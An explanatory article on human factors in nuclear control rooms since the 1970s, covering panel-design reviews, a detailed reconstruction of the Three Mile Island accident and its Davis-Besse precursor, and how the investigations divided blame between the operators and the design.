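# Human factors and cognitive engineering in nuclear control rooms since the 1970s, and their lessons for supervising automated systems

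## What does a nuclear control-room crew do?

Human factors engineering and cognitive engineering are related fields that study how people work with machines. In the nuclear industry, their main subject is the control room, where a small crew runs a reactor it cannot see. Researchers began to study these rooms closely in the 1970s, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, turned a small specialty into a large research programme. Since then, researchers have modelled how operators think, estimated how often they make mistakes, redesigned displays and procedures, and watched licensed crews work through staged emergencies. Their findings interest people outside nuclear power because a reactor crew spends much of its time supervising automatic equipment. People who oversee AI systems do a similar job, though how similar is debatable.

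### Where the heat comes from and where it goes

Three Mile Island had pressurised-water reactors, a common design used to boil water. The heat comes from splitting uranium atoms, which also releases neutrons, particles that can split other atoms. The uranium sits in thin metal tubes that together form the core. Unit 2 had 36,816 of these tubes, according to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Operators regulate the reaction with control rods made of neutron-absorbing metal, pulling them out to start it and pushing them in to slow it. Magnetic clamps hold the rods up. In an emergency, the clamps release and gravity drops the rods into the core. Engineers call this a reactor trip, or scram.

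Two separate loops of water carry heat away from the core. Pumps push the water in the first loop, the reactor coolant, through the core. This water gets very hot but does not boil, because the system keeps it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. It then flows through thousands of narrow tubes inside a steam generator. Water from the second loop, the feedwater, surrounds those tubes, picks up the heat and boils. The steam spins a turbine, condenses back to water and returns to the steam generator.

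The pressurizer keeps the pressure steady in the first loop. It is a tank connected to the loop and partly filled with water, with steam above the water. The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, describes how it works. When the coolant warms up, it expands into the tank and compresses the steam, so the pressure rises. A spray of cooler water then condenses some of the steam, which lowers the pressure. If the pressure falls, electric heaters boil more water to restore it. If the spray cannot keep up, a relief valve releases steam into a separate tank, and safety valves provide a further backup.

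Operators also inferred how much water the whole system held from the level in the pressurizer. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, studied Unit 2 for the NRC and found that no instrument there measured the water level in the core. The pressurizer level is a good guide as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid, but it no longer shows how much water is left once coolant elsewhere in the loop starts turning to steam.

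A trip ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7 per cent of the earlier power just after shutdown, about 2 per cent within an hour and 1 per cent within a day. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat therefore still produces about 70 megawatts right after it stops, and about 10 the next day. The decline is much slower after that.

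The crew cannot turn off decay heat, which is enough to wreck the core. If enough coolant boils away to uncover the fuel, the metal tubes begin to react with water at roughly 2,200°F, which damages them and produces hydrogen. The uranium fuel itself melts at about 5,200°F. So after every trip the crew must keep the core covered with water and keep removing the heat.

Decay heat usually leaves through the steam generators. Auxiliary feedwater pumps (called emergency feedwater pumps by some manufacturers) supply them with water, the water boils, and the crew sends the steam to the condenser or, if that isn't possible, into the air outside. The main coolant pumps are not strictly necessary at this stage, because the natural circulation of hot and cold water can carry the heat away. Other equipment does need power. The NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors* describes cooling pumps that run on grid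 electricity, with on-site diesel generators to supply the emergency pumps if the grid fails.

If the coolant loop leaks, emergency injection replaces the lost water. High-pressure pumps handle small breaks, which leave the loop at fairly high pressure. For large breaks, which empty the loop quickly, the plant has low-pressure pumps and tanks of water under compressed nitrogen. The tanks discharge into the loop without electricity once its pressure drops far enough. The injected water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down.

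### The room and the people in it

Control rooms of the 1970s were big mainly because each switch or dial was wired to a single pump, valve or measurement, so the number of devices on the panels approached the number in the plant. *The Strategic Value of Human Factors Engineering in Control Room Modernization* (Hugo, Kovesdi and Joe, 2018) describes a typical control room as a U-shaped set of boards with thousands of separate controls, indicators and alarms. Such boards could be more than 15 metres long, and designers put what did not fit on the back or elsewhere in the room. The approach came largely from coal- and oil-fired power stations and process plants, according to *The NRC's Human Factors Research Program*, a chapter by a National Research Council panel. It had worked there, and the industry assumed it would work for reactors.

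Malone and colleagues compared three American control rooms designed at about the same time. All three had the reactor panel near the middle, most controls on nearly flat consoles, and most meters on upright panels, and all three allowed one operator to monitor the plant in normal running. They differed a good deal in size. The upright panels behind the consoles at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 held some 1,900 displays, counting indicator lights, while those at the Oconee plant in South Carolina held about 500. Unit 2 also had more than 750 annunciators, which are labelled alarm tiles that flash and sound when a measurement leaves its normal range.

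The shift at Unit 2 had four people: two control room operators who worked the panels, a shift foreman in charge of the unit, and a shift supervisor responsible for both reactors on the site. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, which reproduces the President's Commission's account, adds that all four held NRC licences. They had trained with the utility and with Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier. Alarms went off many times an hour in the control room, and drills had made the operators' first responses to an emergency almost reflexive.

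Other plants divide the work differently. At a Canadian station cited in Kluge's *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (2014), four reactors share one open room, with a single operator at each unit's panels and other staff in support. The team also includes field operators, who walk through the plant. In process plants generally, they check that sensor readings are correct, warm up equipment and spot problems early, and control-room staff keep in touch with them by telephone.

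### What the machines already did

Much of the plant ran itself even then. The pressure settings at Unit 2, which Malone and colleagues and the President's Commission recorded, give some idea of how much happened without anyone touching a switch:

| Pressure in the coolant loop | What the equipment does |
|---|---|
| 2,355 psi | Trips the reactor |
| 2,255 psi | Opens the relief valve |
| 2,205 psi | Closes the relief valve again |
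| 2,155 psi | Normal operation |
| 1,640 psi | Starts high-pressure injection |

The same was true of the feedwater side. If the main feedwater pumps stopped, the turbine tripped and the emergency feedwater pumps started, as designed.

Engineers divided the work this way because no person can respond fast enough to a break in one of the largest pipes, so, as the President's Commission put it, the equipment has to respond automatically. Smaller failures can develop much more slowly, and their outcome may depend on what people do. Automation therefore handled the events that designers had studied most thoroughly, and the crew handled the rest, including odd combinations of minor faults that nobody had analysed in much depth.

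*Human Factors Methods for Nuclear Control Room Design* (Seminara, Eckert and colleagues, 1979) sets out the steps of a normal start-up. The operator pulls control rods, brings the reactor to the point where the chain reaction sustains itself, holds the coolant temperature steady while the turbine gathers speed, and then connects the generator to the grid. As the load rises, the operator switches the reactor controls and the feedwater to automatic. After that, the operator's listed tasks for all three systems in the study (reactor, feedwater and turbine) amount to monitoring.

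This arrangement is called supervisory control. Machines make the moment-to-moment adjustments while a person sets goals, watches and steps in. Kluge describes it as two loops. In the outer loop, the operator chooses a target, such as a temperature. In the inner loop, automatic controllers supply the energy needed to reach it, and the operator checks the result and may adjust the setting slightly.

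Stepping in can also mean overriding an automatic system. At Unit 2, ordinary turbine trips had sometimes lowered the pressure below 1,640 psi and triggered emergency injection. Malone and colleagues found that training and procedures had taught operators to bypass the injection system after such trips. This was usually sensible, but the crew had to judge each time whether the system had responded to a real emergency.

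To make that judgement, an operator needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the plant, what it means and what will happen next. This is unusually hard in a nuclear plant because the crew knows the plant only through instruments, whereas steelworkers can often see and hear the metal they are processing. Kluge ranks nuclear plants as less visible than refineries or steel mills. An operator's action may also take seconds or minutes to show any effect, which makes it easy to act again too soon. A serious fault can bring too much information at once. Kluge cites an estimate that 500 annunciators could change state in the first minute of a severe failure, and more than 800 in the first two minutes. The crew also has to weigh safety against production, because taking a plant off line costs a great deal of money and a doubtful reading may not indicate a real problem.

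### Reading a dial and understanding it

Human factors engineering means designing equipment, procedures and training to fit what people can see, remember and do. Cognitive engineering studies work systems and designs them around how people understand situations and make decisions. The fields overlap, but two examples from Unit 2 show how they differ.

Malone and colleagues found that the identification labels on the radiation monitors, seen from one of the main operating panels, took up only three minutes of arc, or a twentieth of a degree. By the standard used for eye charts, the smallest letters a person with normal sight can read take up five minutes of arc, so an operator at that panel could not read the labels, however well trained. Letters on the upright panels needed to be about a third of an inch high, according to the formula the team used.

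The second is the pressurizer level during the 1979 accident. The display was not very clear (Malone and colleagues criticized its size and its strip chart), but the operators could see that the level was high. They also saw that the pressure was low. Their training had taught them that a leak lowers both, and that water in the pressurizer means the core is covered. A leak at the top of the pressurizer breaks both rules, because the level can rise while the pressure falls and the system loses water. Larger numerals would have made no difference, because the crew already had the readings but lacked an explanation that fitted them.

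The two examples don't divide neatly between human factors and cognitive engineering. Malone and colleagues included the crew's training and emergency procedures in what they called human factors engineering. Still, checking letter heights and reaching distances will reveal an unreadable label but not a misread level. To address the misreading, a designer has to know what operators believe about the plant and which facts would change their minds.

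### Practising on a copy

Both kinds of problem are hard to study in a working plant because nobody is allowed to cause an emergency to see what the crew does. Malone and colleagues used a full-size model of the Unit 2 consoles, made from 280 photographs mounted on foam board. The operators who had been on duty walked through their actions in front of it, which showed where each person had stood and what they could reach. But the photographs did not change when the operators acted, so the model could not be used to test their decisions.

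Researchers can use a full-scope simulator to study how crews respond to faults. It is a working replica of a control room driven by a computer model of the plant, so closing a valve changes the pressures, levels and alarms much as it would in a real plant. Hugo and colleagues describe one at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, where researchers can rearrange the panels to test new displays with experienced operators. Researchers can give several crews the same fault, stop the exercise and compare what each crew did. They can also stage accidents that no plant has ever had.

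A simulator cannot reproduce the circumstances in which a real fault occurs. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, probably within the hour, but they have good reason not to expect a fault on an ordinary night shift. A mistake in the simulator also can't damage a real reactor or cause an evacuation or an expensive shutdown. Good performance there may therefore overstate how quickly crews would notice the same fault at work, although it could also understate it if they take exercises less seriously.

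Simulator training is also limited to the events that the computer model's builders included and that instructors choose to run. Malone and colleagues report that simulator sessions took up only 5 per cent of training time at Three Mile Island. When the pressure fell during the 1979 accident, the operators thought the pressurizer had lost its steam cushion, an event they had never experienced on the simulator.

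## What did researchers find wrong with control rooms before 1979?

Complaints about nuclear control rooms began well before the accident at Three Mile Island. *The NRC's Human Factors Research Program*, a 1988 chapter by a National Research Council panel, lists them chronologically. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said that control-room design, staffing, training and procedures were getting too little attention. In February 1975 Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, reported faults in the safety-system panels at the Zion plant in Illinois and at other plants.

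A fire broke out the same year at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama. *Human Reliability Study* (1976), an internal NRC paper, summarises the lessons. The NRC's review group praised the operating staff but also wanted regular drills and standards for the instruments that operators rely on. Inspectors found that some of the staff's firefighting showed poor training. The fire therefore revealed more about preparation than about panel layout.

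The same paper quotes the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC's large-scale assessment of accident risks, published in October 1975. Its analysts compared nuclear control panels with military design standards and found that the panels generally fell short. They listed controls that looked alike, badly laid-out procedures, too many lights and sounds competing for attention, and too little practice in simulated emergencies.

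In November 1976 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, published *Human factors review of nuclear power plant control room design. Final report*, usually cited as NP-309. A team from the aerospace company Lockheed had examined five control rooms and found problems in all of them. A year later the Aerospace Corporation reviewed 18 control rooms for the NRC and reached an equally negative conclusion, according to the National Research Council panel.

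### How the Lockheed team worked

Seminara and colleagues carried out the Lockheed review over 18 months and describe the method in their follow-up study for EPRI (NP-1118). They visited five working control rooms and the matching simulators. They asked operators and instructors a fixed set of questions, watched operators at work for many hours, measured the rooms and photographed the problems.

They also took checklists, which came from military standards, according to *Human factors in the nuclear control room*, a 1977 article on the review. Such lists could be specific. A sample page from a military checklist includes checks on whether someone can change a bulb from the front of the panel without tools, and whether flashing red appears only when an operator must act at once.

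Task analysis took longer. The analyst breaks a job into steps and lists the decisions and actions each step requires of the operator, along with the readings and controls needed. In the follow-up study, one step in starting a reactor was to keep the neutron signal from growing more than tenfold in a minute, so the operator needed to see the rate of growth and its trend while moving the control rods. If the rate display is several metres from the rod control, the analyst can identify the problem even if nobody has complained about it.

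The Lockheed team also evaluated written procedures and reviewed reports of past errors to see whether the design had played a part. They could not say how often a given defect led to a mistake because, as the Reactor Safety Study had noted, no statistical record of human error rates in nuclear plants existed. So when they called a feature dangerous, they were relying on professional judgement, experience from other industries and some accounts of mishaps.

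### What was wrong with the panels

Many panels had long rows of identical handles, and operators had sometimes turned the wrong one. *Human Factors Engineering Enhancement of Nuclear Power-Plant Control Rooms* (Seminara, Pack and colleagues, 1980) describes how operators tried to prevent such errors. Some painted neighbouring knobs different colours or replaced a handle with one of a different shape. At some plants they ran tape across the panels to group related controls. Operators made many of these changes after a mishap, and the changes varied from panel to panel because nobody had planned them as a whole.

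The official labels were often little help. On one panel, every meter for a set of water tanks repeated "accumulator tank pressure" or "accumulator tank level", which made it hard to spot the few characters that distinguished the tanks. On another panel, the controls for steam generators A, B and C were arranged from top to bottom in one group, from bottom to top in a second and from left to right in a third.

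At some plants, two reactors shared a control room, and designers had made one set of boards the mirror image of the other. An operator who moved between them had to reverse a learned layout and, in a hurry, might reach for the wrong side. Seminara and colleagues considered mirrored layouts particularly harmful.

Cornell (1979), staff director of the NRC's special inquiry into the accident, circulated a draft that summarises the Lockheed findings. In four of the five rooms, some displays were too far away to read and some controls were too far away to reach. Operators often needed footstools or ladders for the back panels and outlying consoles. Four of the five rooms had bad glare. Elsewhere, a control and its display were so far apart that one person had to turn the control while another read out the result.

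Other defects could mislead an operator who had a perfectly good view:

- Some meters failed with the needle resting in the normal range, so a dead instrument looked like a healthy plant.
- Some indicators gave information by going dark. Burned-out bulbs were common, and a dead bulb looks the same as a lamp that is off for a reason.
- Red usually meant that a valve was open and green that it was closed. Neither colour told the operator whether the valve *should* be open.
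- Some chart recorders, built to track 24 measurements, had twice that many. An operator could wait four minutes for a particular reading, long enough for equipment to suffer permanent damage.

The alarm systems had grown to between 400 and more than 2,000 lights. Designers had used them for all sorts of messages, mostly without separating the urgent from the trivial, and operators had come to distrust them because of false alarms. According to the internal NRC paper, operators at Zion had three to five alarms an hour and usually just shut them off.

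### Tape, paint and redesign

In the follow-up study, Seminara and colleagues sorted the remedies by how much they would disrupt the plant. About 70 American reactors were running by 1979, and the control boards for at least as many more were already designed or under construction. The team expected plants to last 40 years, so they started with changes a utility could make without shutting down the reactor.

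Most of the fixes were cheap. A plant could outline related controls with tape, put one large label over each group and leave only the distinguishing details on the small ones. It could fit handles of different shapes, add guard rails where people might lean on a switch, and mark meters with green, amber and red bands. Seminara and colleagues tried this on a drawing of a feedwater panel and made the groups much easier to find without moving any controls. They called such changes "cosmetic" and said that they would improve a board considerably but could not make a bad layout good. For mirror-image rooms, their best suggestion was to assign each operator permanently to one reactor, which would make shifts harder to staff.

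During a planned shutdown of several months, engineers could make more changes, including removing obsolete instruments, clearing a space for the procedure book and regrouping the controls. The team's example arranged the controls and displays for each of four steam generators in a separate column.

For a new plant, the team could design the boards around the operators' tasks. Existing boards often showed rod positions on digital counters on the desk and on dials on the upright panel, although operators had to compare the two. The team put them side by side in the same format. They also favoured a military scheme called the green board, in which every light is green while the plant is normal, so that an amber or red light stands out. They thought the scheme was worthwhile even though it would need extra circuitry to work out what is normal at each stage of operation, and experienced operators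 would have to unlearn the industry's colours.

The researchers tested their panels on full-size mock-ups with four instructors at a Westinghouse training centre. When the instructors walked through start-up, they found one arrangement awkward. They checked that the rods had moved before checking how the reactor had responded, but the panel had these displays in the opposite order, so the team swapped them. A group of 25 designers also reviewed the panels and were mostly positive.

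This is decent evidence that the new panels were workable, but it doesn't show that they would have prevented errors. The mock-ups did not respond to the operators' actions, and nobody compared performance on the old and new boards, an experiment Seminara and colleagues called for. The tape and paint that operators had added to their own boards give some independent support for the cheaper changes, although they show what operators found confusing rather than how much the changes helped. Operators also liked panels drawn as diagrams of the plant, but the team thought these took up too much space for no clear advantage, and it would have taken another experiment to settle the disagreement.

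### Why the warnings had little effect

The National Research Council panel attributed the problems mainly to habit, as the industry had carried over its methods from coal- and oil-fired power stations. The internal NRC paper suggests a commercial motive as well. According to its notes of a February 1976 conversation, utilities made nuclear control rooms look like fossil-fuel ones so they could transfer their existing operators.

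Seminara and colleagues had meanwhile interviewed 20 designers from six firms, 12 at reactor suppliers and eight at architect-engineering companies. Each interview had 30 questions and took about two hours. A designer typically started from a standard board or the firm's last project. Nobody began with a systematic study of what the operators would have to do, so old faults passed from one generation of plants to the next. These findings fit the panel's explanation well.

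The interviews suggest reasons besides habit that the faults survived after people had pointed them out. Many of the designers had never been inside a working control room. Three years or more could pass between finishing a design and starting up the plant. By then the designer had often moved on, and there was no formal system for sending complaints back. At most about half of the projects used a mock-up. The designers had none of the standard human factors handbooks, and they mentioned "client preference" most often. One of them said, "I have no pride of authorship in the layout of the boards." This designer explained that the client would have to live with the boards, and that the NRC only wanted to know whether each function was on them somewhere.

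The utilities, who were the designers' clients, also gave little direction. They had no formal way to request a room that suited its operators. Some handed the layout to their own operators, who knew the work but had no training in design. *Survey of control-room design practices with respect to human factors engineering*, a 1980 article on the interviews, concludes that designers, utilities and the NRC all cared about human factors but that none had clear responsibility for it.

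The regulator could have supplied the missing requirement. Its rules, as Cornell's draft points out, required little more than a control room from which people could keep the plant safe. More detailed guidance appeared during the 1970s, but the NRC generally held a plant to the rules in force when it received its construction permit, and applied later ones case by case. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had received its permit in 1969. The NRC also had no human factors specialists on staff who might have argued that a later standard mattered.

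A comparison that Malone and colleagues made after the accident suggests that a shared industry tradition did not determine every feature of a control room's design. According to Cornell's draft, a senior engineer at the architect-engineering firm made all the layout decisions at Three Mile Island, while at Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, two plants of similar age, teams of managers and operators worked with a mock-up and had to approve each change. A short man standing at the front consoles of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 could not see 470 of the indicator lights on the panels behind, compared with two at Oconee and none at Calvert Cliffs. But Oconee was the worst of the three for reach, with 74 switches and controls more than ten inches too far away, compared with 41 at Unit 2. Three plants are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a utility could avoid some of the faults with the methods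 and people it already had.

By the time the Lockheed review appeared, many boards were already built, and replacing one required a long, expensive shutdown. EPRI paid for a follow-up report on remedies, but it came out in June 1979, three months after the accident.

### Faults that already had a name

The first Lockheed review analyzed some emergency tasks, and in the follow-up the instructors walked through a broken steam pipe, the loss of a feedwater pump, a dropped control rod and trouble with the condenser. But these were standard training exercises, and everyone knew from the beginning what had gone wrong. The layouts came from an analysis of start-up, power changes and shutdown.

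For a known fault, an analyst can list the readings the operator needs and check that they are on the panel. The Lockheed team did this for decisions as well. One of their flow charts shows how to tell whether the control rods are moving properly by comparing several instruments in turn. But the chart starts with the right question already chosen, while in an unfamiliar emergency the crew has to work out which question to ask, and several explanations may fit the first few readings. The operators at Three Mile Island faced this kind of problem when they misread the pressurizer level.

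Some people at the NRC knew of this gap. The Reactor Safety Study had found no data on how operators would respond under the stress of a serious leak, and expected disbelief and inaction at first. The internal NRC paper proposed testing operators under accident conditions, and the Aerospace Corporation's contract asked specifically about performance under high stress and with little time. Still, most of the topics listed in the contract were about layouts, displays and procedures. Researchers in Denmark had begun to study a different subject in the 1960s, namely how people arrive at an explanation of a fault and what makes them give up a wrong one.

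## Why did the operators at Three Mile Island misread the plant?

On 28 March 1979, shift supervisor William Zewe, foreman Fred Scheimann, and control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were on shift at Unit 2. In the first 100 minutes of the accident, more than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped through a stuck valve and a drain line. Several instruments pointed to the leak, but the crew spent most of that time worrying that the system held too much water. This sequence of events comes from the President's Commission, via TMIA.

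### The first eight minutes

The trouble began outside the reactor, in equipment that purifies the feedwater. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow writes that the accident probably started when a faulty check valve let water into the wrong part of this equipment. Staff had noticed the fault before and tried to correct it. Thirty-six seconds after 4:00 a.m., the feedwater pumps began to trip. Within two seconds, the turbine and generator had also shut down.

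The steam generators were now removing less heat, so the coolant warmed up and expanded. The relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. The pressure kept rising until the reactor tripped, eight seconds into the accident. The pressure then fell, and at 13 seconds it was low enough for the relief valve to close. A light on the panel went out, and the crew concluded that the valve had shut.

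The valve had stuck open, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open, not whether it was actually open. The same valve had failed once before at Unit 2, when operators had no easy way to tell whether it was open, so the utility added the light. Perrow counts at least 11 earlier failures of such valves at other plants.

An operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but no water was reaching the steam generators. Workers had closed a valve on each of the two supply lines for a routine test and had not reopened them. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody has established why the crew missed the other. This reactor's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other designs. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened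 them. The Commission thought the delay did little to worsen the damage, but the problem distracted the crew at a bad moment.

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure was low enough to start emergency injection, which pumped about 1,000 gallons a minute into the coolant loop. The crew's readings did not fit together, because the pressure stayed low while the water level in the pressurizer climbed quickly.

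A leak at the top of the pressurizer produces this pattern because water from the rest of the loop flows toward the opening, and any steam that forms elsewhere pushes more water into the pressurizer.

The crew followed their training and trusted the pressurizer's water level, so they concluded that the injection pumps were overfilling the loop. Instructors had taught crews to avoid letting the pressurizer go "solid", meaning that it has no steam left in it. Without a cushion of steam, a small change in temperature causes a big change in pressure, which can damage pipes and valves. About four and a half minutes into the accident, Frederick shut off one injection pump and cut the other back to a small fraction of its flow.

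Roughly a minute later the coolant began to boil. It was at about 580°F, and water at that temperature boils once the pressure drops to around 1,300 psi. The crew could have worked this out from the pressure and temperature gauges and a table of boiling points. But nothing on the panel combined the two readings to show that the water was turning to steam, as the President's Commission pointed out. (Many writers call it the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny.)

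### The next two hours

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Faust later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The paper jammed in the computer that printed out readings. The printouts fell an hour and a half behind at one point, and staff had to sacrifice a lot of data to get the computer going again.

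Water and steam from the relief valve were flowing into a drain tank in the containment building, the concrete shell around the reactor. At 4:11 an alarm indicated high water in the sump at the bottom of the building. Four minutes later a safety disc on the overfull tank burst. The gauges for the tank were behind the main panels, where nobody standing at the controls could see them. The crew eventually turned off the pumps emptying the sump but did not trace the water back to the relief valve.

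At about 4:20 the neutron detectors began to read higher than they should have for a reactor that had shut down. Water normally blocks many of the neutrons before they reach the detectors, but steam bubbles were letting more through. The crew did not recognise the high readings as a sign of boiling.

They also checked the temperature of the pipe leading away from the relief valve. Under a written procedure, a reading above 200°F meant the valve was open. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but the operators remembered readings of around 230°F. They explained even the lower readings by noting that the pipe was usually hot, because the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, and that the valve had opened for a few seconds at the start. Perrow suspects they misread the display because the higher figure did not suit what they already believed.

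By 5:00 the four main coolant pumps were shaking badly because they were moving a mixture of steam and water. Fearing that the vibration would wreck the pumps, the crew stopped two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. They expected natural circulation to take over, but steam was blocking the flow. The steam and water separated, the top of the core emerged from the water, and the fuel began to overheat.

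At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened, someone closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line, at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. He had much the same instruments as the people already there, but he hadn't spent two hours finding other explanations for the readings.

The leak had stopped, but the core was badly short of water and the crew did not immediately restore full injection. A later National Academies volume describes the water level rising slowly over the next half hour, until operators restarted a coolant pump and forced some water into the core. More than half of the core had melted or soon would. The cleanup took many years and cost about a billion dollars.

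The misreading continued into the afternoon, when a sharp pressure spike automatically set off a safety system. An operator testified that the crew had attributed the spike to a possible instrument fault. Perrow thinks this was reasonable, given how many instruments were faulty that day. Some key people never heard about the spike, or about the extreme temperatures measured in the core, because those who saw the readings didn't believe them.

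### What the control room contributed

Malone and colleagues worked for the Essex Corporation, a human factors consultancy. They walked the operators through their actions at the photographic model and also checked the panels against design standards.

Malone and colleagues found that a short operator at the front consoles could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the panels behind. On the sub-panels they examined in detail, the displays failed 91 per cent of the criteria. The operators had altered about 800 labels themselves. Malone and colleagues also placed the plant's procedures in the "stone age". Cornell notes that the procedures gave no guidance on overriding emergency injection, on when to stop the coolant pumps if temperature and level were high and pressure low, or on how to start natural circulation.

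The totals are better evidence of the control room's overall quality than of what caused the accident. A checklist counts a badly placed light the same whether or not it matters, and most of the 503 hidden displays had nothing to do with a leaking relief valve. The walk-through also relied on what people remembered months later, when they already knew what had gone wrong. Four defects clearly mattered: the light that showed the signal sent to the relief valve instead of the valve's position, the drain-tank gauges behind the panels, the lack of a display that warned of boiling, and the lack of a gauge for the water level in the core.

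An earlier event in Switzerland suggests how much the light mattered. According to the NRC's special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, a relief valve stuck open at the Beznau plant in 1974 and the operators found it in about three minutes. Their control room had an indicator driven mechanically by the valve's position, so they could see that it was open. Beznau had a different reactor, and this was a single event rather than an experiment, but the gap between three minutes there and 142 at Three Mile Island is large.

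Perrow reports that an official from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, was reluctant to recommend adding a gauge for the core because it would create other problems. The Commission's members agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage, and they did not think the whole room needed replacing.

### The rehearsal at Davis-Besse

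Eighteen months earlier, the crew at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant near Toledo, Ohio, had faced nearly the same problem and made the same mistake. On 24 September 1977, a false signal in a safety system interrupted the feedwater. The pressure rose and the relief valve opened, then stayed open because a relay was missing from its control circuit, according to an NRC catalogue of events that could have led to severe accidents. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, says in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like Three Mile Island.

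The Davis-Besse operators also saw a high pressurizer level and stopped emergency injection. After 20 to 30 minutes the level collapsed and they had to restart injection. They found the open valve and isolated it before the core was damaged. They were lucky that the reactor was at about 9 per cent power and its fuel was almost new, so there was far less decay heat than at Three Mile Island.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, investigated, and on 1 November 1977 he circulated a memo suggesting that the company advise its customers about when to leave injection running. Another department, Nuclear Services, handled operator training and procedures. According to Jack Devanney's *A Little Background*, an engineer there named Frank Walters replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well.

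Three months later Bert Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, tried again. Dunn managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling. His memo explained that the Davis-Besse coolant had been partly steam, so the high level had not meant that the system was full. At full power, and with older fuel, he wrote, the same actions would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged it. He proposed that operators stop high-pressure injection in only two situations:

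- The low-pressure pumps are delivering more water than the high-pressure ones can, and have done so steadily for about ten minutes.
- The pressure is back to its normal operating value, and the water leaving the reactor is no hotter than in normal operation.

The second condition guarantees that the coolant is below its boiling point. Neither condition held when Frederick cut the flow at Three Mile Island. The pressure was far below normal and still falling. A crew that followed Dunn's rule would have left the pumps on, even without knowing there was a leak.

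In Perrow's account, the training department assured the engineers that operators already had instructions not to cut injection during a leak. Other specialists worried that the proposed rule would make the pressurizer go solid, and the question went to a manager named Karrasch, who did not answer for months. When Walters asked him about it at the water cooler, Karrasch said something like "it's okay, no problem", and hurried off. Walters wondered whether he meant that there was no problem with going solid or no problem with uncovering the core. Nothing more happened until after the accident, when the company quickly sent the warning to every plant with the same equipment.

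A second warning came from Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility considering a similar reactor. He had concluded from an analysis that a small leak could mislead operators into cutting injection. The NRC received the analysis in November 1977 and did not share it. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

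The Kemeny Commission saw this as a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and even studied them, but nobody made sure the answers reached the operators. Karrasch told the Commission that communication had not failed and that the matter had simply been a low priority, and Perrow agrees with him. The two explanations are similar, because a company that doesn't pass on a warning has failed to communicate it, even if the reason was low priority. But better communication alone would not have fixed the problem, since the specialists disagreed about whether the advice was safe.

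### Did the investigations agree?

Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators. It argued that one valve had failed and that the accident would have been trivial if the crew had then followed the correct procedure. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left emergency cooling on, but denied that this explained what had happened. It concluded that "inappropriate operator action" was the major factor that made the incident serious, and attributed that action to deficient training, unclear procedures, the failure of organisations to learn from earlier incidents, and the design of the control room. It held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible for these failings. Physics Today reported the central finding as "people-related problems and not equipment problems", with managers and regulators among the people.

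Rogovin's group, which had commissioned the Essex study, reported in January 1980 that the operators had erred. It also named similar influences beyond their control, along with a lack of diagnostic skill among the site's managers. It thought the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware.

Malone and colleagues concluded that the operators' errors "were not due to operator deficiencies" but to inadequate equipment design, presentation of information, emergency procedures and training. They maintained that their conclusion agreed with the Kemeny Commission's, but Perrow disagreed, pointing to places where the Commission wrote that operators "should have known" they had a leak or were "oblivious" to the danger to the core.

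Both reports accept that the crew made mistakes, and they list almost the same causes for them. The Commission starts with the action that did the damage and works back, while Malone and colleagues start with the reasons for it. The remaining difference is partly one of wording. If nobody has taught an operator that a high level can accompany a leak, one writer may call that a training deficiency and another an operator deficiency. The National Academies volume allows for either, referring to "poorly trained or incompetent operators".

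The two main errors probably differ in whether a competent crew with the same training, instruments and procedures would have done better.

For the cut in injection, the evidence favours Malone and colleagues. It is hard to call the action a personal failing, because the Davis-Besse crew independently did the same thing when they saw the same readings, and experts at the supplier shared the fear of going solid and defended the action.

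The crew's failure to find the leak for more than two hours is harder to excuse. They could have drawn on the sump alarm, the burst disc on the drain tank and a written temperature limit for the discharge pipe. The Davis-Besse operators found their leaking valve much sooner, and the newcomer at Three Mile Island found the leak with the equipment available. Still, the misleading light, the old leak in the valve and the hidden gauges made it easier to keep believing the wrong explanation. The crew share responsibility with the people who designed and maintained the plant, but the surviving evidence isn't enough to divide it precisely.

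Hindsight makes the division even harder. Perrow points out that operators who break a rule successfully get no credit because nobody investigates, while after an accident every choice the operators made is checked against the manual. His later article *Accidents, Normal* adds that investigators rarely look at plants where the same conditions existed and nothing happened. Davis-Besse is a rare case in which they could. The same error there did no lasting harm, so the damage at Three Mile Island depended on the reactor's power and the length of the leak as well as on what the crew did.

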